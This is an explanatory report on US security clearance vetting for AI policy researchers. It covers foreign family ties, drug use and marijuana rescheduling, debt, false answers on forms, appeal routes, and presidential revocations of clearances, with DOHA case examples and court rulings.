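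The case that Ross decided shows how relatives can become a security concern. In 2017, officers of China's Ministry of State Security questioned a Chinese-born American, a branch chief at a US military intelligence agency, while she was visiting the country. They asked about her job, then mentioned her aunt and uncle. She was not close to either and had not thought of them as contacts she needed to report. She told the officers that she worked for the State Department and had no access to secrets, and she reported the encounter when she got home.

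However, an online friend in China had helped her get around currency limits to bring out an inheritance of at least $250,000. Afraid of losing her job, she hid this from US investigators, including the FBI, until she failed a polygraph. Nobody showed that China had used the transfer against her, but it could have, and her lies made her more vulnerable. Ross refused her a clearance in 2025 because of her dishonesty and her foreign ties.

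Chinese officials can put pressure on relatives without violence, for example by cancelling a pension, blocking a promotion or refusing to let an elderly parent travel for medical treatment. They can also detain the clearance holder during a family visit. According to the official summary in *ISCR Case No. 23-00544* (Benson, 2024), China sometimes uses coercion or blackmail against its citizens overseas, and it recruits mainly, but not only, among recent emigrants and the wider Chinese diaspora.

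A loyal person can be vulnerable without knowing it. Foreman thought the applicant, a scientist, would probably resist an open request for secrets but might not recognize a subtle one. A mother-in-law, for example, could pass on a harmless-sounding question at someone else's request. Foreman noted that the applicant was an expert in technology, not counterintelligence, and seemed never to have considered that Chinese officers might detain his wife.

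An applicant's loyalty may also conflict with love for family. In the Hong Kong case, the Appeal Board accepted that the applicant had shown no disloyalty and that her family might be trustworthy, but it called this "beside the point" because even someone of the highest character might put a parent's safety first. The government can reduce that risk in advance by not giving the person secrets to trade. Glowing references from managers and friends seldom win these cases because they address the applicant's character, when the judge is assessing a situation the applicant did not create.

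In January 2025 the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, banned American government personnel there from romantic or sexual relationships with Chinese citizens, the Associated Press reported that April. Previously, staff only had to report such relationships. The ban also covered family members and contractors with clearances. Staff already in a relationship could request an exemption, but if refused they had to end the relationship or leave their post. The ban did not apply to Americans working outside China, whose relationships adjudicators still assess case by case.

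### What the test leaves out

Adjudicators assess how exposed an applicant is to foreign pressure, not how much the government needs the applicant's skills. Harvey called the engineer in his case a "great asset to the United States" but refused him a clearance. The applicant in Lynch's case had founded a company that did classified work for the government, but he had to resign as its chief executive in 2015 because he had no clearance.

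Expertise can count against an applicant. Foreman wrote that one applicant's knowledge of cybersecurity made him "a likely intelligence target". This is reasonable up to a point, since a foreign intelligence service has more to gain from a leading specialist than from a clerk. But people with the rarest skills are then assessed as some of the highest risks, and the value of those skills isn't weighed against the risk. The conflict is sharper for China specialists, who often learned their subject through years of contact with Chinese people.

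DOHA's judges are not well placed to fix this because they hear about one applicant at a time and cannot know how many other people could do the job or what secrets it involves. An agency that wants a particular expert knows both, and SEAD 4 allows conditional approval. But Benson's case shows the limits of that approach. Her applicant followed a written plan for managing contact with his former wife, whom he had suspected of spying for China, and a retired admiral wrote that the company would lose critical knowledge without him. Benson still refused the clearance, although the applicant's failure to report some of his contact with his former wife made his case unusually hard to win.

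The measure of exposure is also rough. Harvey accepted official figures showing that about 80% of US economic espionage prosecutions involve conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That is strong evidence that China spies on a large scale, but it does not show how likely an engineer with parents in China is to give up secrets. To estimate that, the government would have to compare cleared people with and without such relatives, and none of the judges cited a comparison like that. Shriver's handlers won him over with friendship and money, and a check of his relatives would not have revealed either.

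The strict rule may still be right even without such a figure. Spies try not to get caught, so the known cases understate the problem, and a single leak from an intelligence agency can get people killed. The rule is easiest to defend for posts with wide access to intelligence on China, because Chinese intelligence officers would try hard to learn what the holders know. It is harder to defend for a policy job that needs only occasional access to Secret files, but SEAD 4 sets the same guidelines for both.

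## How do drug use, debt and false answers count?

Applicants with no ties abroad can still fail vetting over drug use, debt or a false answer on the SF-86. Unlike having family abroad, these are problems an applicant can usually address, for example by stopping marijuana use, agreeing on a payment plan with the tax authorities or correcting a mistake on the form. Adjudicators therefore pay close attention to what applicants did once they knew about the problem.

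### Guideline H and the Bond Amendment

SEAD 4's Guideline H covers illegal drug use and the misuse of prescription and other drugs. The Security Executive Agent is concerned about drug use because it can impair a person physically or mentally, and because breaking drug laws raises doubts about whether someone will follow rules. The second reason is why occasional use counts even if it never affected the person's work. People with clearances have to follow many rules they may find pointless, such as leaving their phones outside a secure room.

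Any drug misuse can raise a concern, including taking a few of a partner's prescription pills. So can a positive drug test, a diagnosis of substance use disorder, or buying, growing or selling an illegal drug. An applicant who will not clearly commit to stopping has a particularly serious problem.

Past drug use counts less against applicants mainly if it was rare, happened long ago or is unlikely to happen again. It also helps if they admit the use and show a pattern of abstinence. Evidence of abstinence can include avoiding people and places connected with drugs, and signing a statement that accepts future use as grounds for losing the clearance.

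These facts help only people who have stopped using drugs. Under the Bond Amendment, a 2008 law, an agency may not grant or renew a clearance for an addict or an "unlawful user of a controlled substance", and it cannot waive the ban. SEAD 4 extends the ban to sensitive posts. In *OHA Case No. PSH-25-0215* (2026), for example, the Department of Energy cited the amendment alongside concerns about personal conduct.

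Other parts of the amendment restrict access to SCI, special access programs and nuclear weapons information for people who have spent at least a year in prison, received a dishonorable discharge or been found mentally incompetent by a court or agency. Agencies can waive these restrictions in deserving cases, so they have more flexibility under SEAD 4 with former prisoners than with current marijuana users, even occasional ones.

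SEAD 4 does not define "unlawful user" or give a number of days after which someone stops being one. Guideline H sets no minimum period of abstinence. Walsh and colleagues warn that some agencies may want a longer period than others, especially for higher-level positions. Some agencies also set their own minimum as a condition of employment. Published figures for the FBI conflict, so its applicants should go by the Bureau's current recruitment page. Meeting an employer's minimum does not guarantee a clearance, because the adjudicator still has to weigh the whole history.

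### What the 2021 marijuana guidance changed

In December 2021 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told agencies that past recreational marijuana use could be relevant to a decision "but not determinative". Adjudicators were to consider how often the person had used it and whether they could show they were unlikely to use it again, for example by signing a statement. Haines also encouraged agencies to tell candidates to stop using marijuana once vetting begins, which is when they sign the SF-86.

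Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. In January, ClearanceJobs (2022) called it a significant step that would end an earlier expectation of one to two years' abstinence. Two months later, clearance lawyer Sean Bigley told ClearanceJobs that it "didn't change a lot" and mostly put common-sense advice in writing.

Later decisions partly support both views. DOHA's Appeal Board wrote in 2025 that marijuana law was changing and that recreational use sometimes deserves "less, or even no negative inference on judgment". The Board's tone here is much milder than its tone toward relatives in China. But judges still deny clearances to people who used marijuana heavily until recently, and a year without it may not be enough.

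### Three drug cases from 2026

Three DOHA decisions from 2026 show how much the details matter.

| Decision | Drug use | Last use | Honesty on forms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel, August | Marijuana about 100 times over nearly 16 years, LSD five times, psilocybin mushrooms twice | August 2024, shortly before he signed the form | Disclosed everything | Granted |
| Goldstein, July | Marijuana for a decade, at times daily; psilocybin at least five times | January 2025, four months before his clearance form | Lied on a 2020 form, told the truth in 2025 | Denied |
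| Borgstrom, March | Medical marijuana five to seven times a month from 2021 | October 2025, 11 months after he signed the form | Disclosed everything | Denied |

The successful applicant is the closest of the three to an AI researcher. *ISCR Case No. 25-00430* (Nagel, 2026) describes a 31-year-old biomedical data engineer who had finished a doctorate in 2023. He had used marijuana, LSD and mushrooms, sold small amounts of marijuana to close friends in high school, and tried several times to grow it. He had also taken his wife's prescribed lorazepam, a sedative, two or three times when pain kept him awake.

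The engineer reported all of this himself. DoD later added four allegations about the sales and the plants, all of which he had described on his form. His candor gave the government more to use against him, but it also helped him win. Nagel was impressed by the engineer's openness and testimony, and by the support of his many character witnesses. The engineer had also signed a promise to abstain and received a favorable evaluation from a drug counselor.

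The delay before his hearing probably helped him too. When he signed the form in September 2024, he had last taken mushrooms less than seven weeks earlier, so he could not have shown much of a pattern of abstinence. By the hearing in May 2026, he had abstained for about 21 months.

The second applicant had some similar evidence, including a negative hair test, a favorable psychological evaluation and a signed promise. But Goldstein (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01391*, found that a year of abstinence was too short after such a long habit. The applicant had known since 2018 that marijuana was illegal under federal law. In 2020, he told the government that he had tried it once and would not use it again, but he kept using it. His new promise was therefore less convincing than a first one would have been. Unlike Nagel's applicant, he did not testify, because he had asked for a decision on the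 written record.

The third applicant lost his case even though he reported his marijuana use on the form. He was a contractor's account executive who had got a state medical marijuana card after back surgery because he was wary of opioids (Borgstrom, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01001*). His company's security officer did not know whether people with clearances could use medical marijuana.

By June 2025, the applicant understood that federal law prohibited marijuana use. In August, DoD warned him in a Statement of Reasons that his use could disqualify him from a clearance. He kept using it until his card expired in October. Borgstrom believed his promise to stop, but refused the clearance because he had continued after the warning. He added that the applicant might succeed later with a longer record of abstinence.

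The number of times someone has used marijuana is therefore a poor guide to the result. An applicant who used it often in college but stopped before applying may be in a stronger position than one who still takes a few edibles a month during vetting. Judges also have considerable discretion, and another judge might not have agreed with Nagel that drug use in August 2024 was long enough ago.

### Does federal rescheduling make a difference?

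Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and Schedule I has the strictest controls. In April 2026 the government moved some marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III. The change covered medicines approved by the Food and Drug Administration and products regulated under state medical marijuana licenses, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Places FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Products Containing Marijuana* (2026). Recreational marijuana stayed in Schedule I.

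In September, an appeals court refused a request from a drug-testing industry group and a drug company to pause the order (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). By the end of October, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had begun to approve more than 900 medical marijuana dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*).

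The government is separately considering whether to move the rest of marijuana to Schedule III. DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) lists transcripts for 11 days of hearings, which were due to begin in June. The agency had filed its final brief by November 9, according to Angell's *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing* (2026). The government appears not to have made a final decision by early December.

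None of this lifts the bar on current users. Guideline H and the Bond Amendment cover drugs in all five schedules, so marijuana in Schedule III is still a controlled substance. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) therefore concludes that the April order has no practical effect on clearances, and advises that applicants and clearance holders still may not use medical marijuana, even where their state allows it.

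The firm's conclusion is the safe one to act on, but its reasoning doesn't settle whether medical users are barred. The Bond Amendment bars *unlawful* users, and people lawfully take many controlled drugs, including some in Schedule III, on a doctor's prescription. Someone who takes an approved marijuana-based medicine as prescribed should not be an unlawful user, and a patient with a state card might now argue the same. Borgstrom did not have to consider that argument because he made his decision a month before the order. Until the Director of National Intelligence issues new guidance or the Appeal Board rules on the argument, a patient who relies on it is taking a considerable risk.

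Recreational users would gain little even if all marijuana moved to Schedule III, because using it without a prescription would still be illegal, as it is for anabolic steroids, which are already in that schedule. To help recreational users, the government would have to remove marijuana from the schedules, or Congress would have to change the Bond Amendment.

Cannabidiol (CBD) is a compound from the cannabis plant that does not cause a high. Walsh and colleagues warn that many CBD products are not federally regulated and may contain enough THC, marijuana's main intoxicating ingredient, to cause a positive drug test.

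### Psychedelics, travel and use while cleared

Guideline H treats psychedelics like other illegal drugs, and LSD and psilocybin are in Schedule I. The more lenient 2021 guidance on past recreational use covers only marijuana, so an applicant who took mushrooms cannot rely on it. Nagel's decision shows, however, that occasional past use can be mitigated.

The timing was worse for Goldstein's applicant, who started taking psilocybin after his first round of vetting, while he worked on government contracts. He bought some of it online. Goldstein accepted that the applicant had used psilocybin less often than marijuana, but still thought it reflected badly on the applicant's judgment.

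Official interest in psychedelic medicine has not changed the standard. In November 2026, a Senate committee recognized the drugs' therapeutic potential in reports on spending bills, according to Angell's *Senate Panel Wants To Keep Blocking DC From Legal Marijuana Sales* (2026). In the same reports, the committee told officials to keep testing workers in safety-sensitive jobs for marijuana, regardless of its schedule under federal law.

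Using a drug in a country where it is legal may also count against an applicant. Under Guideline E, which covers personal conduct, doing something abroad that is legal there but illegal in the United States can raise a concern if it leaves the person open to pressure. A researcher who bought marijuana legally after a conference in Toronto should therefore not assume that the purchase is irrelevant to a clearance because Canadian law allowed it.

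Drug use is more serious once someone has a clearance, because that person has already agreed to the rules. Guideline H lists it as a separate concern, which applies only to people who already have classified access or a sensitive post. In one case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, DoD alleged that a man who had held a Secret clearance since 2015 used marijuana from about 2019 to April 2024, and bought and used psilocybin in 2023. Borgstrom decided that the concern did not cover the applicant in his case, who was still waiting for a first clearance.

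Walsh and colleagues say that living with someone who uses illegal drugs, including marijuana, can also raise concerns about a clearance holder, because it may look like approval. Borgstrom counted it against the applicant that he was trying to reconcile with his wife, who still used marijuana. A researcher in a shared house in San Francisco could face similar questions about a roommate's drug use.

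### Should past marijuana use count at all?

In September 2026, Democrat Jamie Raskin and Republican Zach Nunn introduced a bill in Congress to stop agencies from refusing jobs or clearances because of past marijuana use. It would also help people who had already lost opportunities for that reason, according to Angell's *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (2026). The bill would go further than the 2021 guidance, which still lets adjudicators consider past use.

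The security argument for keeping that discretion is that past marijuana use can show how a person treats rules they find inconvenient. Goldstein's applicant broke a promise to the government, and Borgstrom's ignored a clear warning. An adjudicator who had to disregard marijuana use might miss such evidence. The argument is weaker for someone who used marijuana a few times in a state where it was legal and stopped before applying, because this shows little except that they broke a federal law that many states no longer support.

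Drug rules may also put off technology workers who would have passed. DOHA's decisions cannot show how often this happens, because they include only people who applied. A person who hears that marijuana is "disqualifying" may not realize that the absolute ban applies only to current users, and may never look for a sponsor. Clearer recruitment advice could correct that misunderstanding without changing who qualifies for a clearance.

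### Debt and unpaid tax: Guideline F

The government reviews applicants' finances under Guideline F mainly because people who cannot pay their debts may be more tempted to sell secrets, and people who ignore their obligations may also neglect security rules. Money trouble can also be a sign of another problem, such as gambling or addiction.

The Security Executive Agent lists nine kinds of financial concern, including being unable or unwilling to pay debts, consistently living beyond one's means, committing fraud, hiding gambling losses and failing to file or pay taxes. There is no maximum debt or minimum credit score. Walsh and colleagues say that adjudicators look for responsibility and honesty, and that bankruptcy is not automatically disqualifying.

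A large student loan can therefore matter less than a small tax bill. Suppose Hannah, the imaginary DoD applicant, owes $90,000 in student loans and has made every payment on time. A colleague who owes $4,000 in tax and has ignored two years of letters has a more serious problem, because they have broken a legal duty to the government that is deciding whether to trust them with secrets.

Failing to file a tax return counts separately from failing to pay. This can affect researchers with irregular incomes. A fellowship may pay a stipend, or a think tank a consulting fee, without deducting tax, leaving the recipient to work out what they owe. American citizens also generally have to file US returns while living abroad, which someone on a two-year fellowship in Oxford might not know. An honest misunderstanding is easier to explain if the person files the missing returns as soon as they find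 out.

The cause of a debt also matters. Job loss, illness, divorce and identity theft can mitigate the concern, but only if the person then acted responsibly. A researcher who fell behind on rent when a nonprofit lost its funding probably has a reasonable explanation. It would be stronger with proof that they contacted the landlord, agreed on a repayment plan and kept to it. Guideline F specifically recognizes an arrangement with the tax authority over unpaid tax, if the person is complying with it. Someone who disputes a debt needs documents to support their position.

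A single overdue bill is unlikely to lead to a refusal, according to Walsh and colleagues. A pattern of ignored bills is more worrying, especially if it continues during vetting. Applicants may also have to answer for debts they share with a partner.

Financial problems can combine with other concerns. Ross (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00677*, refused a clearance in June to a contractor applicant who represented himself and had not mitigated concerns about either money or drugs. He had applied in July 2024, but DCSA did not send him its Statement of Reasons until December 31, 2025. A wait of more than 17 months is frustrating, but it gives an applicant time to set up a payment plan and build a record of keeping to it. A plan that begins only after the government objects is less persuasive, because the applicant may just be trying to save the job.

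### Unexplained wealth and cryptocurrency

Wealth is also a concern under Guideline F if the person's known legal income cannot explain it, because the money might come from crime, including spying. For example, a recent graduate who took a payment like the one Glenn Duffie Shriver took from Chinese intelligence could have spending or savings that their income would not explain.

The concern about unexplained wealth disappears if the money came from a legal source. This matters for people who leave AI companies, since a 29-year-old engineer may have made millions of dollars by selling shares. An investigator may ask about the money, but pay records, sale documents and tax returns should show where it came from.

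Guideline F does not mention cryptocurrency, so its ordinary tests apply. An adjudicator would probably want to know how the applicant paid for the coins, where any large transfers came from and whether the applicant paid tax on the gains. Someone who bought bitcoin through a US exchange and kept the records should be able to answer these questions fairly easily. A large payment from an anonymous wallet would be harder to explain, even if it was an honest fee for programming work. An account at a foreign exchange could also raise questions about foreign financial interests.

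### Shares in AI companies and outside work

Owning shares in an AI company is mainly a matter for government ethics rules, which are separate from security vetting. A federal criminal law bars executive-branch employees from working on particular matters that would affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. An official may have to sell shares, stay out of certain decisions or get a waiver. A BIS engineer with a large holding in a chip company could pass vetting and still be unable to work on that company's export licenses. Selling the shares would solve the ethics problem, but it wouldn't resolve a vetting problem such as unpaid taxes.

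SEAD 4's rule on conflicts of interest, Guideline L, covers outside work rather than investments. It can apply to paid or volunteer work for any organization that analyzes or publishes on intelligence, defense, foreign affairs or "protected technology". Many think tanks that study AI policy fit this description. The worry is that someone might reveal classified information while writing or speaking on the same subject in their spare time.

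Concerns about outside work are usually easy to resolve. A security office can review the work and find no conflict, or the person can give it up when told to. A researcher who joins DoD and wants to keep an unpaid think tank fellowship should disclose it, since failing to report outside work is itself a concern.

### False answers: Guideline E

Guideline E covers dishonesty, poor judgment and unwillingness to follow rules. The guidelines generally list facts that "may be" disqualifying, but under Guideline E, refusing to cooperate with vetting, or to answer investigators' questions fully and truthfully, "will normally result" in an unfavorable decision.

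A false answer counts against an applicant only if it was deliberate. Forgetting a short trip or getting a date wrong can be an honest mistake, although an applicant who leaves out only embarrassing facts may have trouble persuading an adjudicator that the omissions were accidental. Lying to an employer or to a doctor assessing the applicant for a clearance also counts.

Other parts of Guideline E could also affect people from AI companies, because they cover releasing a company's confidential information and breaking a written commitment made as a condition of employment. An engineer who leaked internal documents to a journalist could face questions under both, even if the leak exposed a real safety problem. SEAD 4 does not address that situation directly. The engineer could point to the circumstances and motive, which adjudicators have to consider, but an agency that handles secrets may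 worry about someone who decides alone when to break confidentiality.

Hiding a fact on the form can do an applicant more damage than the fact itself. Suppose an applicant used marijuana 20 times at college and stopped five years ago. An adjudicator would probably not refuse a clearance for that alone. But if the applicant writes "never" on the form, they have recently lied to the government and created a secret that someone could use against them.

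Vetting depends heavily on people telling the truth about themselves. Investigators can check records and talk to friends, but they cannot reconstruct someone's whole life. After a person receives a clearance, their agency relies on them to report a suspicious approach or a lost document, even if it makes them look careless. Someone who hid a minor fact to get the job might later hide a serious mistake for fear of losing it. That fear led the military intelligence official in Ross's 2025 case to hide how she had moved her inheritance.

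An applicant can sometimes repair the damage by correcting a false answer. The correction must be prompt, in good faith, and made before anyone confronts the applicant with the truth. Guideline E also makes an allowance for people who left something out on bad advice from a lawyer or security officer, if they cooperated fully once they knew better. Walsh and colleagues suggest that applicants in this position contact their security officer at once and record who gave the advice and when.

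Goldstein's applicant waited almost five years to correct a false answer. On a 2020 form for a public trust position, he wrote that he had used marijuana once, in January 2018. He had actually been smoking it about every other day around that time. He later explained that it had taken him a year to find his first job after college and that he "lied out of fear". He disclosed both his actual use and the earlier lie on his 2025 clearance form. Goldstein gave him credit for the disclosure but found that he had not mitigated the concern about his conduct.

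That outcome may discourage others from correcting an old lie, since the applicant might have been cleared if he had repeated it. But the lie would have had to go undetected in interviews with his friends and former roommates, and possibly in a polygraph. A more generous rule for late corrections might lead more applicants to tell the truth. It would also make the first lie less risky, because applicants could deny everything to get a job and confess once they were established in it.

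## Can a refusal or a withdrawal be challenged?

Most people who are refused a clearance can reply in writing and appeal, but only within the executive branch. Courts almost never consider whether the agency made the right decision. Since 2025, President Trump has withdrawn clearances by direct order without the usual steps, and an appeals court is considering whether the people he singled out can sue.

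### How often agencies refuse

The government publishes no current refusal rate. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* collects the figures that exist, and the newest one that includes a total number of cases is from fiscal year 2021. DoD's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases that year and denied or revoked clearances in 1,810 of them, or 0.22%. This rate doesn't measure an applicant's chance of refusal, because the total also includes alerts about existing clearance holders and decisions on suitability and identity cards.

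Intelligence agencies had much higher refusal rates in fiscal year 2015, the last year for which the Director of National Intelligence's office identified them by name. The CIA refused 8.5% of initial cases, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency 7.0% and the NSA 6.1%. The FBI and the State Department each reported 0.1%, but they reject some candidates at an earlier suitability review and do not count those as clearance refusals. The director's office later removed the agencies' names and then blanked out the figures. It has released no report in the series since April 2020, although Congress still requires that four of its committees receive the agencies' totals.

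The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) posts its decisions one by one, without totals. Its director has said that 98% of cases end favorably, which would mean that up to 2% do not. That is about nine times the 2021 figure from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), but the two numbers probably cover different cases.

All these figures leave out people who withdrew, people whose employer gave the job to someone else during the wait, and people who never found a sponsor. The underlying records are also poor. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret contractor cases in one quarter of 2024, but GAO found only 142 in its files.

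The only published breakdown of refusals by guideline covers 486 contractors whom DoD refused in 2017. Money problems featured in 378 cases, foreign influence in 33 and foreign preference in 23. All 486 had received an interim decision between 2014 and 2016, so they may not be typical. Foreign ties probably account for a larger share of refusals among AI governance researchers than among these contractors.

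### A contractor's appeal, step by step

Contractors' staff have the most formal rights, which stem from the case of William Greene, an engineer who lost his clearance in the 1950s because of statements by people he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorized that procedure. President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractors' staff a hearing. DoD's current process has four main steps.

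1. **Statement of Reasons.** DoD sends the applicant its allegations.
2. **Written reply.** The applicant has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath, and chooses between a hearing and a decision on the written record. DoD can refuse the clearance if no reply arrives.
3. **Hearing or written decision.** At a hearing, a DOHA judge hears witnesses, whom both sides can question. Applicants may bring a lawyer at their own expense. Those who choose the written route receive the government's file and have 30 days to respond to it.
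4. **Appeal.** Either side can appeal within 15 days of the decision. The Appeal Board looks for legal or factual errors and accepts no new evidence.

A hearing is usually better for an applicant whose case depends on credibility, since a judge cannot assess sincerity from a file. An applicant who relies on a new payment plan or a longer period without drugs must present that evidence before the judge decides, because the Appeal Board will not consider new evidence.

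A successful challenge can come too late to save the job. The biomedical engineer whom Nagel cleared in August 2026 had submitted his form 23 months earlier. If an employer withdraws the position before a hearing begins, DoD normally closes the case without a decision.

DCSA can sometimes grant conditional approval instead of refusing, but only under five guidelines, which Jones lists as sexual behavior, finances, alcohol, drugs and criminal conduct. Foreign influence is not one of them, so DCSA may give supervised approval to an applicant with unpaid taxes but does not offer it to one with parents in China.

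### Federal employees and intelligence recruits

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets minimum rights for federal employees and applicants. The agency must explain its decision in writing, as fully as national security permits, and consider a written reply. The person may also appear before an official and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. An agency head can personally withhold any of these rights to protect national security.

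| | Contractor's employee | DoD civilian | Intelligence agency applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal appearance | Full hearing before a DOHA judge | Meeting with a DOHA judge, who only makes a recommendation | Meeting with an agency official |
| Final decision | DOHA judge or Appeal Board | DoD appeals board | Agency panel or agency head |
| Published reasons | Yes, without names | No | No |

The middle column follows DoD's 2017 manual on personnel security and shows the route that Hannah, the imaginary applicant for a DoD policy job, would use if DCSA refused her a clearance. If she did the same work for a contractor, the judge who heard her evidence would also decide her case. The Energy Department has its own hearings office, which handles about 140 contested cases a year.

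Recruits to intelligence agencies are in the weakest position to challenge a decision. An agency can withdraw a conditional job offer for reasons unrelated to the clearance, such as general suitability, which leaves the recruit with no clearance decision to appeal. Even a recruit who is refused clearance may see only part of the evidence.

Finding the right route can be difficult. In *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026) found official information about vetting inconsistent, incomplete and hard to find, which is a serious problem for someone with 20 days to answer.

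Losing a job and losing a clearance are separate legal matters. In July 2026, a divided federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired the officers over assignments related to diversity and accessibility. In August, the government asked the full court to reconsider.

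### Why courts rarely review the merits

Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal convictions and his failure to disclose some of them. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not decide whether the Navy had been right to refuse Egan a clearance. The Board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed its procedures, and whether Egan could have moved to a job without that requirement.

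The Court gave two main reasons. The President's power to control military and intelligence secrets comes from the Constitution, so it does not depend on a law passed by Congress. A clearance decision is also a prediction about what someone might do, and the Court thought outsiders were poorly placed to judge how much risk an agency should accept. It added that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance".

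Judges have applied *Egan* well beyond that board, so a researcher refused a clearance because her parents live in Chengdu cannot ask a court to decide that they pose little risk. She may be able to argue that the agency broke its own rules, but winning would normally get her only a new decision, which could be another refusal.

The Supreme Court left more room for constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a man after he disclosed that he was gay. The Court let him pursue constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. That case concerned a job rather than a clearance, and the Court has never settled whether someone can sue the government for withdrawing a clearance to punish speech.

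### What a refusal does to later applications

If DoD refuses a clearance to a contractor's employee, that person cannot reapply for one year from the first unfavorable decision. After that, the person needs an employer willing to sponsor a new application and must show what has changed. Other agencies set their own rules.

The refusal also stays on the record. Applicants must state on the SF-86 whether any agency has ever denied, suspended or revoked their clearance, so a later adjudicator will know about the refusal and may ask for the earlier file. Someone who withdraws before a decision has no refusal to report, though the agency keeps whatever its investigators collected.

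A one-year bar on reapplying can amount to a permanent one if the reason for the refusal doesn't change. An applicant refused over recent marijuana use can return with two more years of abstinence, but a researcher refused because of a Chinese spouse's parents may have nothing new to show.

### Clearances withdrawn on the President's orders

Since January 2025, Trump has had clearances withdrawn from dozens of former officials who signed a letter about Hunter Biden's laptop, and from political opponents, lawyers and serving intelligence staff. In February 2025, he told intelligence agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted him. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described that order when it ruled on a later one against the law firm WilmerHale.

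A March 2025 order named 15 people, including Joe Biden, New York Attorney General Letitia James and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Trump's stated reason was that their access was "no longer in the national interest".

Chris Krebs led CISA during Trump's first term and rejected the President's claim that the 2020 election was rigged. In an April 2025 memorandum, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended those of everyone at his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, pending a review of whether they served the national interest, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs left the company within days.

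In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials on Trump's instructions. She accused them of politicizing or leaking intelligence. Some had worked on the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump.

On August 7, 2026, the Trump administration also revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary, accusing him of disclosing sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denied disclosing anything classified and said he would sue (Riccardi and Toropin, 2026, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*).

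### How the courts have ruled

Trial judges have ruled against the government in the best-known cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that federal judges in Washington had blocked clearance suspensions at four law firms: Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey. Each judge found that Trump's order was retaliation and violated the firm's right to free speech. Other firms made deals with the administration to keep their clearances.

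Zaid won an injunction on December 23, 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Judge Amir Ali accepted that under *Egan* courts may not second-guess a prediction about national security, but nobody had made an individual assessment of Zaid. The court could therefore examine how the government had withdrawn his clearance without deciding whether he deserved one.

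Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed on several constitutional claims. The government appeared to have punished him for representing whistleblowers. It had also damaged his reputation and his ability to practice his profession without giving him a chance to respond, and had interfered with his clients' choice of lawyer.

The injunction protects only Zaid, not the 14 other people named in the order. The government said in January that it would obey the injunction while it appealed, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke his clearance again for new reasons. In March, it said it would drop its appeals in the law-firm cases, then changed its mind, and the court let the appeals continue.

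The appeals court in Washington heard arguments in May 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. There is also no sign of a decision on the suspension at SentinelOne.

### Presidential power against free speech

The Justice Department argues that the Constitution lets the executive branch decide who has access to secrets, so no court may order the President to restore a clearance. *Egan* supports this argument. A judge who restores a clearance may not know what secrets are involved, but forces the President to share them with someone he does not trust. Lawsuits over motive could also require officials to explain sensitive decisions in court. Gabbard made a simpler version of the argument in 2025, when she called a clearance "a privilege, not a right".

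At the May hearing, a government lawyer said that courts could not intervene even if a president revoked a clearance because of the holder's race or religion, or because the holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

Zaid's lawyer told the court that this would give presidents "a blank check for forbidden government retaliation". The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight Institute support him in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). They can point to a long-standing rule that the government may not withdraw even a discretionary benefit to punish speech. For example, an agency generally cannot cancel a contract because the contractor criticized the mayor or the President, even though nobody has a right to a government contract. Former officials and whistleblowers' lawyers often know most about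 government failures, and they may keep quiet if they could lose their work for speaking.

The free-speech argument is stronger when the government has skipped its own process and made its motive public, as in the Zaid and law-firm cases. A judge can then find retaliation without weighing intelligence. Kendall's case would be harder because the government has accused him of a specific security breach. Even if Zaid wins on Ali's reasoning, a future administration could revoke a critic's clearance by opening an ordinary review and finding a plausible concern, and *Egan* would largely prevent courts from reviewing that decision.

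### Does this reach AI policy researchers?

There appears to be no documented case of an agency refusing or withdrawing a clearance because someone had worked for an AI company, an advocacy group or a particular funder. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because most agencies do not publish their decisions and few applicants want to publicize a refusal.

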